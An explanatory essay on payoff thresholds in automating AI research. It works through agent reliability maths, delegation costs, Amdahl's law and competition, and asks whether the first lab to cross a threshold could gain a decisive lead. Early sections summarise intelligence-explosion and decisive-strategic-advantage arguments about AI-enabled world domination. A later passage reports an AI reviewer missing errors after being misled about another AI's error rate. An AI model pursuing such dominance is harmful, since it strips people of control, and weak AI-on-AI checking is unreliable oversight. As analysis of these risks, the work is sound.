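# Payoff thresholds in AI research automation and the lead of the first project to cross one

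## What is a payoff threshold in AI research?

A payoff threshold is a level of capability at which a small further gain brings a disproportionate gain in usefulness. The idea comes from a long-running debate about how suddenly artificial intelligence might change the world. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, uses the example of boats, which may improve at a steady pace even though there may be a threshold in whether anyone can reach the next island. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do whatever intellectual work people can do.) Suppose the island is 100 kilometres away and shipwrights add five kilometres of range a year. Going from 85 to 90 kilometres makes fishing slightly better, while the same five-kilometre gain from 95 to 100 lets people reach the island.

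A payoff threshold in AI research would be a point at which AI systems, improving at their ordinary pace, suddenly become far more useful for building better AI systems. If there is such a point, the first laboratory to pass it might gain a large lead over the others, though much else would also have to be true for that to happen.

The debate often confuses three quantities: what a system can do, what it is worth to a research project, and how far one project is ahead of another. Suppose two laboratories, North and South, each gain one point a month on a capability test, and North has just reached 100 while South is at 97. A system scoring under 100 adds 5% to a laboratory's research output, and one scoring 100 or more doubles it. North's capability gap over South is three points, or about 3%. Since reaching 100, North also does research at nearly twice South's rate. North's lead time, meaning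 how long South will need to reach the same score, is still three months. Each of these correctly answers the question of how far ahead North is, so people can easily mistake one for another.

### How large is a jump?

AI Impacts speaks of a discontinuity when a single advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led people to expect. It states the size in years: how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* works through a case. The last record, five years ago, stood at 600 units, and the trend was two units a year. Now somebody reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, five years have really gone by, and so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a straight-line trend the rule is:

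size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (past progress per year) − (years since the last value)

Because of the subtraction at the end, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress overnight shows no discontinuity under the rule, since it has only returned to its trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and a jump of at least a hundred years large.

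Years are a convenient unit because they allow a comparison between ships and chess programs, but the number of years depends heavily on the curve fitted to past progress. The *Great Eastern* was a nineteenth-century civilian ship far bigger than anything before it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it around 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, that is, by a constant percentage a year, but 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been hyperbolic, with the percentage itself rising.

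The answer also depends on the measure. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which removed the seeds from cotton, was a jump of 10 to 25 years of progress in pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day. It tentatively doubts that the gin was a large discontinuity in cost relative to the value of the cotton, though it may have been a moderate one. Claims about payoff thresholds concern the second kind of measure, which tracks what a thing is worth to its users.

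AI Impacts' own example from AI is chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and publishes their ratings. The 2018 page finds a discontinuity in these ratings in 2007, worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a fuller 2020 case study, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years, well under the ten-year bar. According to the case study, the association seems to have moved some programs to much faster computers at about the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the top of the list, and both changes pushed the record up.

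Chess is another case of steady progress crossing an important threshold. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under standard tournament conditions, and AI Impacts treats that match as the point at which chess AI became superhuman. That date would be hard to find in the Swedish ratings, because ordinary chess programs improved steadily both before and after it. The match mattered because people cared about one particular level of play, the champion's, and nothing in the ratings curve marks that level.

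### What AI research consists of

The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses "frontier AI R&D" for all the work of designing and scaling up the most capable general-purpose models. Such a model is a huge collection of numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. Researchers mostly look for ways to get a better model from the same chips and data, or to make good use of more chips and data.

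The work usually begins with an idea, such as that feeding the training data to the model in a different order would let it learn faster. Somebody writes the code, and the team runs experiments in which they train small models with and without the change and compare them. Analyzing the results can be difficult because a difference between two small models can come from the idea, from chance or from a bug. If the result looks real, the team has to judge whether it will hold in a model a thousand times larger. A few ideas that pass go into the next large training run, which can occupy a very large number of chips for months. The team then evaluates the finished model to learn what it can do and where it is unsafe, and the results give the researchers their next questions.

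Attempts to test AI systems on this work divide it in similar ways. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents a research question and incomplete starter code from influential AI papers, then had them form hypotheses, design and implement an experiment, run it and analyse the results. It did not test them on choosing the question, which is a large part of what a laboratory pays its best people for. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US government's catalogue of occupations, divides the workflow of a leading AI company much more finely, into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI systems automate each task from 0 to 5. A system may be very good at twenty of these tasks and very bad at five, and its value to the laboratory as a whole is not obvious in advance.

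All this work draws on four inputs: people, experimental compute, inference compute and data. Experimental compute is the computing power used for trial runs, as distinct from the final training run of a model meant for release. Inference compute is the computing power used to run trained models. It hardly counted as a research input while people did all the thinking, but it counts once AI systems write the code and read the results, because a laboratory can then add research labour by running more copies of those systems. Data includes both the text and other material that models learn from and the records that experiments produce.

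The inputs cannot freely replace one another. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected AI to help with designing experiments, removing subtle bugs, allocating resources and analysing results. They named computing power for large experiments, real-world data collection and the time experiments take to run as possible bottlenecks. Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

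### The argument in five links

With the vocabulary in place, the argument that a payoff threshold in AI research could put one project far ahead runs as follows.

1. Usefulness jumps. At some level of capability, a modest further improvement makes AI systems much more useful for AI research.
2. Nobody smooths the jump away in advance. Heavy spending or cruder earlier systems have not already delivered most of the gain by the time a project reaches that level.
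3. One project crosses first, and some time passes before the next one does.
4. The gain compounds. The project uses its more useful systems to build better ones, which are more useful again.
5. Rivals cannot copy the advance in time, whether by hiring people away, reading publications, stealing the model or finding the same methods for themselves.

The first two links are about what systems are worth to a project, the third is about lead time, and the fourth is about turning extra research back into capability. The fifth is also about lead time, but under pressure from competitors who can see that something has happened.

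The third link is close to trivial by itself, since someone is always first. The length of the interval and what the leader can do with it matter more. In the invented case above, North crosses three months before South. During those months North does six months' worth of research at the old pace, and South does a little over three. Once South crosses, both laboratories work at double speed, and North keeps a lead of about three months' worth of work. That lead is useful, but it isn't domination. The argument needs the fourth link to show that the lead keeps growing, and the fifth to show that South can't catch up by easier means.

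An argument with this many steps can also sound more probable than it is. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 17% chance. The 70% is only an illustration, and the steps are surely not all equally likely to hold. If one of them failed, that would not prove that leads stay small, because a project might pull ahead in some other way.

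### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the idea is that improvements compound. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He did not discuss competing projects in that passage. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did so in late 2008, in a series of blog posts now collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He said Douglas Engelbart had come closest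 to trying this. Engelbart's team, which aimed to build tools that would help build better tools, demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure largely to weak feedback, because the team's output did not turn quickly enough into an input to its own further work. With AI, he expected a discontinuity at the point where a system understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do, which is a payoff threshold in AI research, though he did not call it that.

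In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the front-runner in machine intelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, now the usual label for the end of the chain. He defined it, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes him, as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He thought a lead of some months might be enough if the leader's system became strongly superintelligent in that time. Such an advantage is far greater than a commanding share of the market, and what it requires changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be good enough today. The same entry lists a 2019 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo argues that even a gradual takeoff could end in such an advantage.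 The payoff threshold became a separate argument in February 2018, when Katja Grace of AI Impacts set out to write down arguments that until then had often been made only in private conversation. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) explained that she thought a takeover of the world could happen without a step change in anything, but was less likely that way. Paul Christiano published his own account of slow and fast takeoff at the same time. AI Impacts lists eleven reasons to expect a jump, with separate entries for "payoff thresholds" and "intelligence explosion". The two are distinct because crossing a threshold does not in itself improve a technology, just as reaching an island does not make a boat better, and a feedback loop can speed up gradually without any threshold. The five-link argument needs both. AI Impacts found the threshold argument weak, mainly because people who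 see an outsized reward coming will spend heavily to reach it early.

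## How can steady gains in capability make an AI system suddenly useful?

The first step of the argument needs a reason why usefulness would jump while capability grows at its usual pace. Three reasons are worth working through with numbers. First, mistakes compound over a long task. Second, handing a task to an AI system takes a person time whether or not the system succeeds. Third, the parts of research that AI cannot do limit the gains from automating the rest.

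### Mistakes multiply over a long task

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own by writing and running code. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it finishes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each step will finish about three such tasks in every 100,000. At 99% it finishes 37% of them, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. The last improvement is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it turns an agent that usually fails the whole task into one that usually succeeds.

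Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s. The answer, in steps, is about

ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can finish is still growing exponentially.

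Whether this counts as sudden depends on how quickly the error rate falls. METR tracks it indirectly through a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found horizons doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, a model's success rate on one particular task rises from 10% to 90% as its horizon grows 22-fold, or about four and a half doublings. That takes about two and a half years if horizons double every seven months, and about a year and a half if they double every four. At the faster rate, South, the invented laboratory three months behind North, would never trail North's success rate by more than 19 percentage points, so North's agent would always be better, but there would be no month in which it was reliable and South's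 was hopeless.

The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve did. An agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. High reliability comes late under this model, because the task an agent can finish 80% of the time is only about a third as long as the one it finishes half the time, and the task it can finish 99% of the time is about a seventieth as long. METR found a wider gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

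Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure change during a task, and Ord changed his mind. He now thinks an agent's failure rate probably falls as it gets further into a task. Agents therefore do better than his first model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, so high reliability takes longer to reach. Under the range of curves Hamilton found for the best models, the 50% horizon must double between five and seven and a half times for average success on tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%.

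Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that METR's curve cannot establish that risk declines, because it compares short tasks with long ones. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would bend the curve in the same way even if the risk within each task were constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations. Under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, Zhao finds that repeated runs of five leading models in METR's earlier data release count against a constant or declining risk. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained its human times. The dispute has limited bearing on payoff thresholds, because average success on tasks of a given length rises slowly under either explanation. Any sharp thresholds occur in individual tasks, and a laboratory has thousands of tasks.

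*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tests the shape of the decline more directly, over 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 pairings of a model with a kind of task, the success rate fell geometrically with task length, as the simple formula predicts. In the other eight, it followed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some critical length. Such cliffs could make payoff thresholds sharper, because a small improvement that moves the cliff toward longer tasks would turn failure into success for every task just beyond its old position.

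Steps are not really independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes within 15 turns. Models also made more mistakes later on when the experimenters planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and the best of them in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

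That result suggests that reliability itself might jump if a training method stopped mistakes from causing more mistakes. Learning to recover from mistakes would have a similar effect. An agent that errs at 1% of steps, but notices and fixes nine errors in ten, performs like an agent that is right 99.9% of the time. Its success rate on the 100-step task would be 90%, compared with 37% if it fixed none. When METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs, they noticed that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older one that tended to repeat them. This kind of improvement can also be gradual, as a model learns to fix two errors in ten and then four.

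### The dispute over emergent abilities

A few years ago, researchers had a dispute about sudden jumps in language models that depended on the same arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper listed dozens of cases. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

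Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that most such jumps come from the way answers are scored. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of L digits right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability of about p to the power L, which stays near zero and then rises sharply even while p improves smoothly. They admit that the digits are not truly independent, but the approximation matched the published curves. When they rescored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens (chunks of text, such as a few digits), performance improved gradually instead of jumping. More than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

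Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact-match scoring may make compounding gains look like emergence, but they thought the explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Later studies have not fully settled the dispute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps that still appear under two continuous metrics and that begin once a model's prediction error in training falls below a certain level. But Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of more than 5,700 models on twelve benchmarks, which found no such sharp transition in any of them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation compatible with both findings. They trained hundreds of small models at each of several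 sizes, varying only random details of the training. Near the critical size, the models fell into two groups, one that could add longer numbers than it had trained on and one that mostly could not. A chart with one model per size may therefore show a jump even though the share of models that acquire the skill rises smoothly.

If anything, the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues support the idea of payoff thresholds. A laboratory often scores its agents as harshly as the tests they studied, because training code that is 95% correct may be worth nothing until somebody fixes the rest. Smooth improvement can create a payoff threshold when only complete success counts. The threshold need not be a surprise, however, because anyone who measures partial credit can see it coming.

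Because of the random variation, the arrival of a skill can still be a little surprising. Near a critical size, two laboratories could train nearly the same model and, by chance, only one would get the skill. However, the evidence comes from small models and from partly retrained ones of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the unlucky laboratory could try again or train a somewhat larger model.

### Delegation has a fixed cost

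A researcher who gives a task to an agent has to explain it and then check what comes back. Suppose the task would take her eight hours, briefing and checking take two, and if the agent fails she does the whole thing herself. When the agent succeeds with probability p, her expected time is

2 + (1 − p) × 8 hours

This is below eight hours only if p is above 25%. The break-even success rate is the time for briefing and checking divided by the time for doing the task, so if briefing and checking took six hours, she would need an agent that succeeds more than 75% of the time.

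On the 100-step task, she spends about 10 hours with the agent that is right 90% of the time at each step, because she briefs it, checks its work and then does the job anyway. The 99% agent reduces this to 7.1 hours, a saving that might not be worth the irritation. The 99.9% agent reduces it to 2.8 hours.

Above the break-even point, the time the agent saves her rises gradually from zero, without a jump. At 25% success it saves her nothing, and at 30% it saves her 24 minutes. Most of the gain comes at much higher success rates. Her speed-up is 1.3 when the agent succeeds half the time, 2 when it succeeds three times in four, and 4 when it never fails. It cannot exceed 4, because she still spends two hours on briefing and checking.

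Real figures are much like the invented ones. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations and used the same formula to estimate how much time they could save. On the 220 tasks in its published subset, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 to review a model's attempt. Ignoring the model's running time, that puts the break-even point at 27%. OpenAI announced that frontier models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares that figure with GDPval's own speed-up for GPT-5 when an expert reviews everything and redoes what fails, which is between 1.12 and 1.39. Lijo calculates that review time alone would keep this speed-up below 3.6 however good the answers were.

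Both the invented example and GDPval's formula assume that checking catches every failure. That is optimistic for research, where a subtle bug can produce a believable result. Suppose the researcher misses one failure in five, and the team loses 40 hours building on a false result each time. A failed attempt now wastes 14.4 hours on average instead of eight, and the break-even point moves from 25% to 58%. With the 99% agent, which used to save her almost an hour, an eight-hour job now takes 11.1 hours. With the 99.9% agent, it still takes only 3.4 hours. Imperfect checking therefore raises the threshold and increases the difference in time between agents just below it and those above it.

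Lijo's model of checking suggests that there is no second, bigger jump in usefulness when agents become so reliable that nobody needs to check them. In the model, a reviewer who looks for longer is more likely to find any error, and a sensible reviewer stops when further looking takes more time than it saves. The time worth spending therefore shrinks steadily as the error rate falls. If a missed error loses ten hours, a found one takes ten minutes to fix, and finding one takes five minutes on average, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Just above that rate, the reviewer is already checking very little, so stopping altogether changes hardly anything.

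But the reviewer has to know the error rate. Lijo calculates that she would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below the threshold. A cautious laboratory might keep checking thoroughly until it had that evidence, then stop almost at once. Its productivity would jump some time after the agents had become good enough, and the date would depend as much on its record-keeping as on its models.

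Quick, easy checks can lower the threshold instead. If automatic tests can immediately show whether a program works, a researcher can run the 99% agent five times and keep whichever attempt passes. If the attempts are independent, a 37% chance of success on each gives a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts are far from independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that the agent always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. So repetition mostly helps with tasks that an agent can sometimes do.

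### The slowest work holds back the rest

Suppose a piece of research takes a team 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of it a hundred times faster. Those 90 days become 0.9 of a day. The other ten days are still ten days, so the project takes 10.9 days and the team is about nine times faster. In general, if AI does a share f of the work s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 when arguing that there are limits to splitting a computation among many processors. If AI does its share of the work 100 times faster, automating 50% of the work doubles the team's speed, 90% makes the team nine times faster, 99% makes it 50 times faster, and 100% makes it 100 times faster. Automating the last 1%, the bottleneck task, therefore doubles the team's speed, just as automating the first half did.

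The late jump depends on AI being far faster at everything else by the time the last task is automated. If AI is only ten times faster on its share of the work, automating the last one per cent raises the overall speed-up from 9.2 to 10, a barely noticeable change. If it is a thousand times faster, the speed-up rises from 91 to 1,000.

AI Impacts discusses a similar idea, which it calls uneven skills. To replace a person at a job, a machine needs at least minimal ability at every part of it, and by then it will be far better than the person at some parts. For instance, the first self-driving cars safe enough for all roads might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that new technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them, so people can use most of its strengths early. It grants that some strengths do not transfer. A computer that thinks fast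 but cannot drive safely cannot make a human driver think faster.

Amdahl's law treats the amount of each kind of work needed for a research result as fixed, but laboratories can change those amounts. If AI writes code easily but judges ideas badly, a laboratory can try many more mediocre ideas and use experiments to find the ones that work. Abundant code then partly substitutes for good judgement. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation could accelerate economic growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count the 2017 paper among the foundations of the economics of self-improving AI. In such models, the results depend heavily on how easily an abundance of one input makes up for a shortage of another.

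A standard way to express this is an average with an adjustable exponent r. People still do their share of the work at the old speed, which counts as 1, and AI does its share at 100:

speed-up = ((1 − f) × 1ʳ + f × 100ʳ)^(1/r)

When r = 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. Lower values of r make them poorer substitutes. At r = −1, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law. As r approaches negative infinity, substitution becomes impossible, and the slower kind of work determines the overall speed.

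| Share automated | Perfect substitutes (r = 1) | r close to 0 | Amdahl's law (r = −1) | r = −2 | No substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 | 10 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 90% | 90 | 63 | 9 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 99% | 99 | 95 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the left-hand columns, most of the gain comes long before automation is complete, and automating the last one per cent of the work adds little. A late jump appears only when the kinds of work are poor substitutes for one another. At r = −2, automating the last one per cent brings a tenfold gain, and with no substitution it brings the whole gain at once. Anyone who expects a sharp threshold at full automation is therefore assuming that the kinds of research work substitute poorly for one another, which also implies that AI will be disappointing up to that point.

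Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could be the weakest link. Agents may lack taste, meaning a good sense of which ideas to pursue, and so leave people with work that the agents cannot speed up. Data, inference compute or experimental compute may also run short, and fully automating the thinking would not provide more experimental compute. If chips were the weakest link, a laboratory could automate every researcher's job and still be in one of the upper rows.

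Reassigning staff makes the jump smaller. The right-hand column applies if everyone stays in their old job, but a laboratory that automates coding will give its programmers other work. Suppose a project has 100 people, each doing a different essential task. AI takes over 99 of the tasks, and the 99 people who did them move to the one that remains. If that task divides neatly among them, it now goes 100 times faster, and the jump at full automation disappears. But research is hard to divide this way. Programmers cannot all become good judges of research ideas in two weeks, and an experiment takes just as long when 100 people are waiting for it as when one person is.

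The last bottleneck can also ease gradually. If AI automates 99% of the work and does it a hundred times faster, the overall speed-up is 50. If better tools also double people's pace on the last 1%, the speed-up rises to 67, and if they make people five times faster, it rises to 84. An assistant that helps people with the hardest part of research would deliver most of the final doubling, from 50 to 100, before it can do that part alone.

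### What blurs a threshold

The examples so far mostly concern a single kind of task. Epoch AI's catalogue of research work at a leading AI company lists more than sixty kinds, which differ in length, difficulty and how hard they are to check. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that how quickly success declined with length depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the choice of model. If every task has its own threshold, there may be no threshold for a laboratory's work as a whole.

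Two hypothetical laboratories illustrate how much the mix of task lengths matters. The first does only 100-step tasks. The second divides its working time equally among tasks of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. In both, briefing the AI system and checking its work take a quarter of the time that doing the task would take, checking catches every failure, and people delegate only when they expect it to save time.

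| Accuracy per step | Speed-up, all tasks of 100 steps | Speed-up, mixed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.03 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 99.9% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 99.99% | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 99.999% | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The first laboratory gets most of its benefit from a single tenfold cut in errors, when the AI's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. At the second laboratory, no tenfold cut raises output by more than about 60%. Its shortest tasks become worth delegating when errors fall below 13% of steps, and its longest when they fall below 0.014%. The error rate has to halve about ten times to get from the first threshold to the second, which would take more than three years even at one halving every four months.

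Differences in checking time spread the thresholds further apart. A good set of tests can check a bug fix with little human effort, so an agent that succeeds one time in ten may be worth using. A proposal to change how the next large model trains might take as long to evaluate as to write, in which case no success rate below 100% would justify delegating it. Laboratories will delegate work that is quick to check years before work that is slow to check.

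This variety smooths the gains from delegation, because tasks cross their thresholds one after another. Under Amdahl's law, however, the last task to cross can still limit the speed of the whole project. If that task is a real bottleneck with no good substitute, overall speed jumps when it is finally automated, even if progress on the other tasks was gradual. So in a real laboratory, a sudden gain is most likely to come from removing the last bottleneck, and least likely to come from agents in general becoming worth using.

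### Competing with people, and running thousands of copies

AI Impacts considers two further reasons why AI in particular might cross a payoff threshold. The first is that people do nearly all the world's intellectual work, so an AI system that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better could suddenly take over much of it. This could happen even if human-level intelligence is nothing special in nature. Deep Blue crossed a threshold of this kind when it beat Kasparov.

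AI Impacts finds the argument weak. People vary in skill, so there is no single human level to pass. Even compared with one particular person, a machine will be better at some tasks and worse at others, and an employer rarely has to give all the work to one or the other. In the delegation example, an agent that succeeds at 40% of a researcher's tasks is clearly worse than she is but still saves her time. AI Impacts would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow in some dimension that matters everywhere. A few decisions in AI research come close to an either-or choice, such as which set of changes goes into a training run that will occupy most of a laboratory's chips for months. If an AI system's judgement on that question went from slightly worse than the chief scientist's to slightly better, the laboratory might switch from ignoring its recommendations to following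 them. The results need not jump, though, because the system's choices would be only slightly better than the chief scientist's.

The second argument is that a laboratory with one artificial researcher could soon have thousands, because building the first system of a new kind takes enormous effort and running another copy takes very little. AI Impacts thinks this argument is confused. Almost every product takes less effort to copy than to develop, software most of all, yet new software seldom causes a discontinuity, because each copy replaces a copy of something slightly worse. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agents that each do a tenth of a researcher's work. A new version that is 10% better raises the total from 1,000 researchers' worth of work to 1,100, the same percentage gain as for a single copy.

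AI Impacts does allow that copying may amplify a discontinuity that has another cause. If nobody used the old agents because they were below the break-even point, and each new agent adds a twentieth of a researcher's output, then 10,000 copies raise the total from zero to that of 500 researchers. Recruiting and training an employee takes months, but a new model can run on every available chip within days. Copying therefore removes a delay that would normally spread out the effect of any threshold, which seems to be the part of the argument worth keeping.

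Even so, researchers' time limits how many copies of an agent a laboratory can use. In the delegation example, each task takes two hours of a researcher's time, so she can brief and check at most four a day. A laboratory with 500 researchers could handle 2,000 day-long tasks a day if none failed, leaving 8,000 of its 10,000 agents idle. If agents could brief and check one another, the number of useful copies would depend on inference compute instead of researchers' hours.

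Lijo tested a small version of this by having an AI reviewer check short briefs, each containing nine figures, that another AI system had drafted from company filings. When the reviewer knew the drafter's true error rate, it checked more figures as that rate rose, though it tended to check either all of them or none. When Lijo told it that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The correct figures were available in public documents, whereas an AI reviewer of experimental results would have to judge claims that nobody has confirmed, from agents whose error rate nobody has measured.

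## Would competition and cruder early systems smooth out the jump?

The arguments for a jump so far take the growth of capability as given, but laboratories choose how much to spend on it and can often see a large reward coming. AI Impacts argues that people will spend so much to reach such a reward early that little of it is left when they get there. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that someone will already have built a slightly worse system and collected much of the gain. If either is right, a threshold could exist without giving anyone a sudden advantage.

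### The gun example

AI Impacts imagines that a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second, and that extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. Current guns manage 100 metres a second. A manufacturer can charge a hundred times as much for a gun that passes the threshold, so manufacturers will put in effort until such a gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. If they succeed, muzzle speed jumps from 100 to 500 metres a second. The value of making guns does not jump, because costs have risen about as much as prices, and buyers pay much more for the better gun.

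Suppose an ordinary gun costs $100 to make and is worth $110 to its buyer, which is $1.10 of value per dollar of cost. A 500-metre gun is worth $11,000, but at first it would cost $50,000 to make, so nobody makes one. Once better methods bring the cost just below $11,000, somebody starts selling them. The new gun then delivers about $1 of value per dollar of cost, no better than the ordinary one. That rises to $2 when the cost falls to $5,500 and $10 when it falls to $1,100. The hundredfold gain therefore arrives gradually, over however many years the cost takes to fall.

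AI Impacts concludes that theory gives more reason to expect smooth progress in things people care about directly, such as economic value, than in technical measures such as muzzle speed, but it does not know how well supported this argument is. Its one supporting example is nuclear weapons. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as effective, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Yet AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were a cheaper way of causing explosions, though it calls its evidence weak. The Manhattan Project, which built them, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

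The nuclear case also shows a limit of the argument from cost-effectiveness. A government at war cares less about whether a bomb is cost-effective than about having one when its enemy doesn't. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and their high cost did not reduce that advantage. A laboratory could likewise spend so much on reaching a threshold that it makes no profit, and still own a system that its rivals lack.

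The size of the jump also depends on how the cost is split between training the system and running it. In the gun example, each gun is expensive. If the first AI system able to replace a researcher costs as much to run as the researcher's salary, a laboratory gains almost nothing by switching, and its output grows gradually as running costs fall. But suppose most of the cost is in training, and the finished system does a researcher's work for a hundredth of the salary. A laboratory with a payroll of 1,000 researchers could then spend half of it on running the system and get the labour of 50,000. The amount of research labour would jump even if the training cost more than that labour is worth, in which case value per dollar would not.

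### Four assumptions behind the argument

In AI Impacts' example, the makers know the threshold is at 500, enough of them can afford to try for it, the inventor keeps the gain, and spending more speeds up progress. AI Impacts does not examine whether these conditions hold in AI research, so how well each one holds there is a matter of judgement.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to transform research, though tests that give partial credit should show systems getting closer to that level. Investors may not need to know the exact level if they expect a reward at some point. They make their worst mistakes when they don't know there is a reward at all. Grace thinks this happened with nuclear weapons, because people seem not to have recognised that they were possible until a huge effort to build them was already well worthwhile. Investors are unlikely to overlook automated AI research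 in this way, since Good described its potential reward in 1965.

The second condition matters because a manufacturer without rivals could put off an expensive development programme until it became cheap, and then most of the gain would arrive at once. Rivals make waiting dangerous. Only a handful of companies can pay for the largest training runs, but that is probably enough to stop any of them from waiting.

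A laboratory that automates its own research uses the results itself, so it keeps the gain as long as nobody copies its methods. If rivals could copy them within weeks, laboratories would have little reason to pay to automate first. They would all invest too little, and whoever finally crossed the threshold would get a larger gain relative to the cost of crossing it. Competition would then have failed to smooth out the jump, but the gain would also spread too quickly for anyone to pull far ahead.

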